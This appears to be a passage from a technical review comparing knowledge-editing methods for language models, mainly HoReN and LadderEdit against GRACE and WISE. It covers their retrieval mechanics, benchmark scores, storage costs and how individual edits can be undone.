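The softmax turns the similarities between the query and the keys into weights that add up to 1. With β = 20, if one key is clearly the closest, it gets most of the weight, and q_new is almost the same as that key. With γ = 0.1, the query moves only a short way towards it. If the cosine between the moved query and the nearest key exceeds a threshold c, the key matches, and HoReN adds that key's value to the layer's output at the last prompt token.

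If a rephrasing is 35 degrees from the right key and that key gets all the weight, the step brings it to 31.7 degrees. The threshold for Llama 3.1 8B is a cosine of 0.85, or 31.8 degrees, so the rephrasing now matches. A query midway between two keys gives them equal weight and doesn't move.

HoReN takes only one step because repeated steps would pull unrelated queries toward the stored keys too. The HoReN paper proves that the standard, undamped version of the update always settles on a point among the stored keys, even if the query is unrelated to all of them. In the paper's test, locality fell from about 0.95 with two steps to 0.6 with four and 0.07 with eight or more. One step without normalising first also gave a locality below 0.1.

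The table shows results after 10,000 sequential zsRE edits, the longest run for which all three methods have published scores. Each cell again gives reliability, generalisation and locality.

| Model | GRACE | WISE | HoReN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 / 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.36 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 / 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.21 / 0.20 / 0.76 | 0.99 / 0.89 / 0.99 |
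| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.00 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.31 / 0.30 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.93 / 0.97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.99 / 0.66 / 0.98 |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-32B | 0.43 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.54 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 0.97 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, HoReN continued to 50,000 edits. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and generalisation above 0.91, while locality fell to 0.89.

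These are the best codebook results on rephrasings so far, and the researchers edited the same layer with all three methods. But the comparison favours HoReN, because they chose its threshold and its share of tokens separately for each model and kept GRACE at its default initial radius of 1. That radius probably caught no rephrasings on Llama-2-7B in Lin and colleagues' test. GRACE's low reliability on the two largest models also suggests a problem with training its values, because an edited question always matches its own key.

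The effect is also surprisingly large. On Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 edits, the added step raised generalisation from 0.33 to 0.93. But with γ = 0.1, one step can turn a query by at most 6.4 degrees, and by only 3.3 degrees if the query moves straight towards a key and ends at the threshold. So if the step alone explains the gain, about 60% of the rephrasings must start in a narrow band just outside the threshold.

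That is possible, since a few more steps also changed locality sharply. But if so, a plain lookup with a slightly looser threshold, about 0.79 to 0.82, might work nearly as well. *HoReN* doesn't report that test, so it is unclear whether the step does more than widen the region around each key.

A wider region should do the most damage to closely related facts, and a test on WikiBigEdit supports this. The test measures locality with questions whose answers should stay the same, but which share subjects and similar relations with the edits. After 3,000 edits on Llama 3.1 8B, HoReN scored 0.63 on locality and 0.75 on generalisation. AlphaEdit, which changes the model's weights, scored much lower on locality, at 0.17, but the test didn't include GRACE. A company that uses HoReN to correct one fact about a person should expect some of the model's other answers about that person to change.

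HoReN doesn't make the codebook faster or smaller. With 1,000 edits, it took 100 milliseconds per query, the same as GRACE. AlphaEdit, which adds nothing to the finished model, took 30 milliseconds.

The researchers estimate that HoReN needs more storage than WISE only after 14,000 to 15,000 edits, but they leave out the keys. They say including the keys would roughly double HoReN's storage. That estimate seems too low for Llama 3.1 8B, where each key comes from inside the feed-forward layer and has 14,336 numbers, while each value has 4,096. Counting both, HoReN exceeds WISE's 58.7 million numbers after about 3,200 edits. At 50,000 edits it would need 922 million, more than a tenth of the model's size.

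### LadderEdit: keeping less of each correction

Storage is a much bigger problem for methods that train a separate LoRA adapter for every edit. An adapter is again a low-rank weight change, but here it holds only one edit and covers more of the model. In *LadderEdit*, each adapter for Llama 3 8B has rank 8 and contains 5.05 million numbers. At two bytes per number, 10,000 adapters take 101 GB, over six times as much as the model itself.

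LadderEdit trains each adapter in full and then compresses it. It uses singular value decomposition to split the adapter's weight change into eight components, ordered by size, and keeps only the first r, which gives a smaller adapter of rank r. On 512 zsRE edits, the first component contained about 55% of the change (measured by the sum of its squared weights), the first two contained 75%, and the first four contained 90%.

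For each edit, LadderEdit first predicts the lowest rank that will work. It predicts a low rank if the discarded components are small and the full adapter passed its own tests by a wide margin. It then tests the smaller adapter on the edited question, a rephrasing and unrelated questions. If the smaller adapter fails, LadderEdit adds components one at a time until it passes or reaches rank 8.

One edit was supposed to make the model name Spartak Myjava as Stanislav Romanov's team. At rank 1, the model answered "FC Spartak Mytishchi", a different club that shares the name Spartak. Adding a second component restored the right answer.

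Most edits don't need the adapter's full rank. In a test with 1,000 zsRE edits, 79% stayed at rank 1 and another 16% at rank 2. Compression improved a few edits. For example, when a man's occupation should have been "architect", the full adapter produced "archaeologist", while the rank-1 version produced an answer that included both words.

Compression reduces accuracy only slightly. After 2,000 zsRE edits on Llama 3 8B, the compressed and full adapters had the same scores: 0.94 for reliability, 0.89 for generalisation and 1.00 for locality. On Qwen2.5-7B, reliability fell from 0.77 to 0.76 and generalisation from 0.89 to 0.87. After 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits on the same model, LadderEdit scored 0.75, 0.84 and 0.98, but there are no scores for full adapters after that many edits.

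In another test, compressing the adapters worked better than deleting some of them to save the same amount of memory. Keeping only 91 of the 512 full adapters gave an overall score of 0.42 on zsRE. Keeping all 512 edits at rank 1 took less memory and scored 0.77, and LadderEdit scored 0.87.

All these scores depend on LadderEdit being given the edit that each question belongs to. That is fair when comparing full and compressed adapters, but not when comparing LadderEdit with GRACE or WISE. Yu, Qiu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 edits, in which a separate text-search model had to find the edit.

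| How the system finds the edit | Full adapters | LadderEdit |
|---|---|---|
| The test supplies it | 0.95 / 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Contriever, trained on edit prompts | 0.91 / 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.86 / 0.99 |
| E5-large | not tested | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.99 |
| MPNet, with no extra training | not tested | 0.85 / 0.81 / 0.98 |

Even with the weakest search model, LadderEdit gets 81% of the rephrasings right, while GRACE gets 37% after the same number of edits. The full adapters match LadderEdit here, so the advantage over GRACE comes from the search model and the richer correction. The search test goes up to only 1,000 edits, and finding the right edit among 50,000 is harder.

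At 10,000 edits on Llama 3 8B, LadderEdit reduces storage by a factor of 5.2, from 100.93 GB with full adapters to 19.44 GB. That is still more than the 16 GB the model itself takes, and about 53 times as much as a GRACE codebook with 10,000 entries.

Some of the published figures don't fit together. The reported saving reaches a factor of 11.8 at 50,000 edits, but it can't exceed 8, because every edit keeps at least one of its eight components. The reported factor of 5.2 is more credible, because it roughly agrees with the mix of ranks. The average score after 2,000 zsRE edits on Llama 3 8B is 0.94 in one table and 0.91 in another. Most edits end up at rank 1, yet with the stated threshold of 0.05, the rule for predicting the rank would almost never propose rank 1 for an adapter that loses 45% of its change at that rank.

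### Undoing an edit, and the data each design needs

All of these designs leave the original weights unchanged, so removing the added parts restores the original model exactly. The designs differ in how easily a developer can undo a single edit and in whether making one requires anything beyond the mistake and its correct answer.

| Design | Undoing one edit | Data needed besides the edit |
|---|---|---|
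| GRACE | delete its entry, and restore any radius that a split changed | none, except to tune the radius |
| MELO | retrain the block without it | none, except to tune the radius |
| WISE | retrain the shared copy without it | unrelated examples |
| MEMOIR | no clean way if edits share weights | none for the trigger, in principle |
| HoReN | delete its entry | none, except to tune the threshold and the share of tokens |
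| LadderEdit | delete its adapter | rephrasings and unrelated questions for every edit |

In MELO, deleting an edit's key may not undo the edit, because the same question can match a neighbouring key that switches on the same block, which still contains the correction. Retraining the block on the other edits in its batch would be quick but could slightly change how those edits behave.

HoReN is close to GRACE, but deleting an entry is simpler in one respect because there are no radii to restore. However, if a new edit matches an existing entry with the same answer, HoReN retrains that entry's value instead of adding a new entry, so deleting the entry removes both edits. Deleting a key also slightly changes how far other queries move before the comparison.

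LadderEdit separates edits most cleanly because no two share an adapter, but it needs test questions for each edit. If a company had only a user's complaint that the model named the wrong pope, it would have to write a rephrasing of the question and some unrelated questions before it could safely compress the correction. When the researchers reduced the test questions' topic coverage from 99% to 38%, the average score fell from 0.95 to 0.84.
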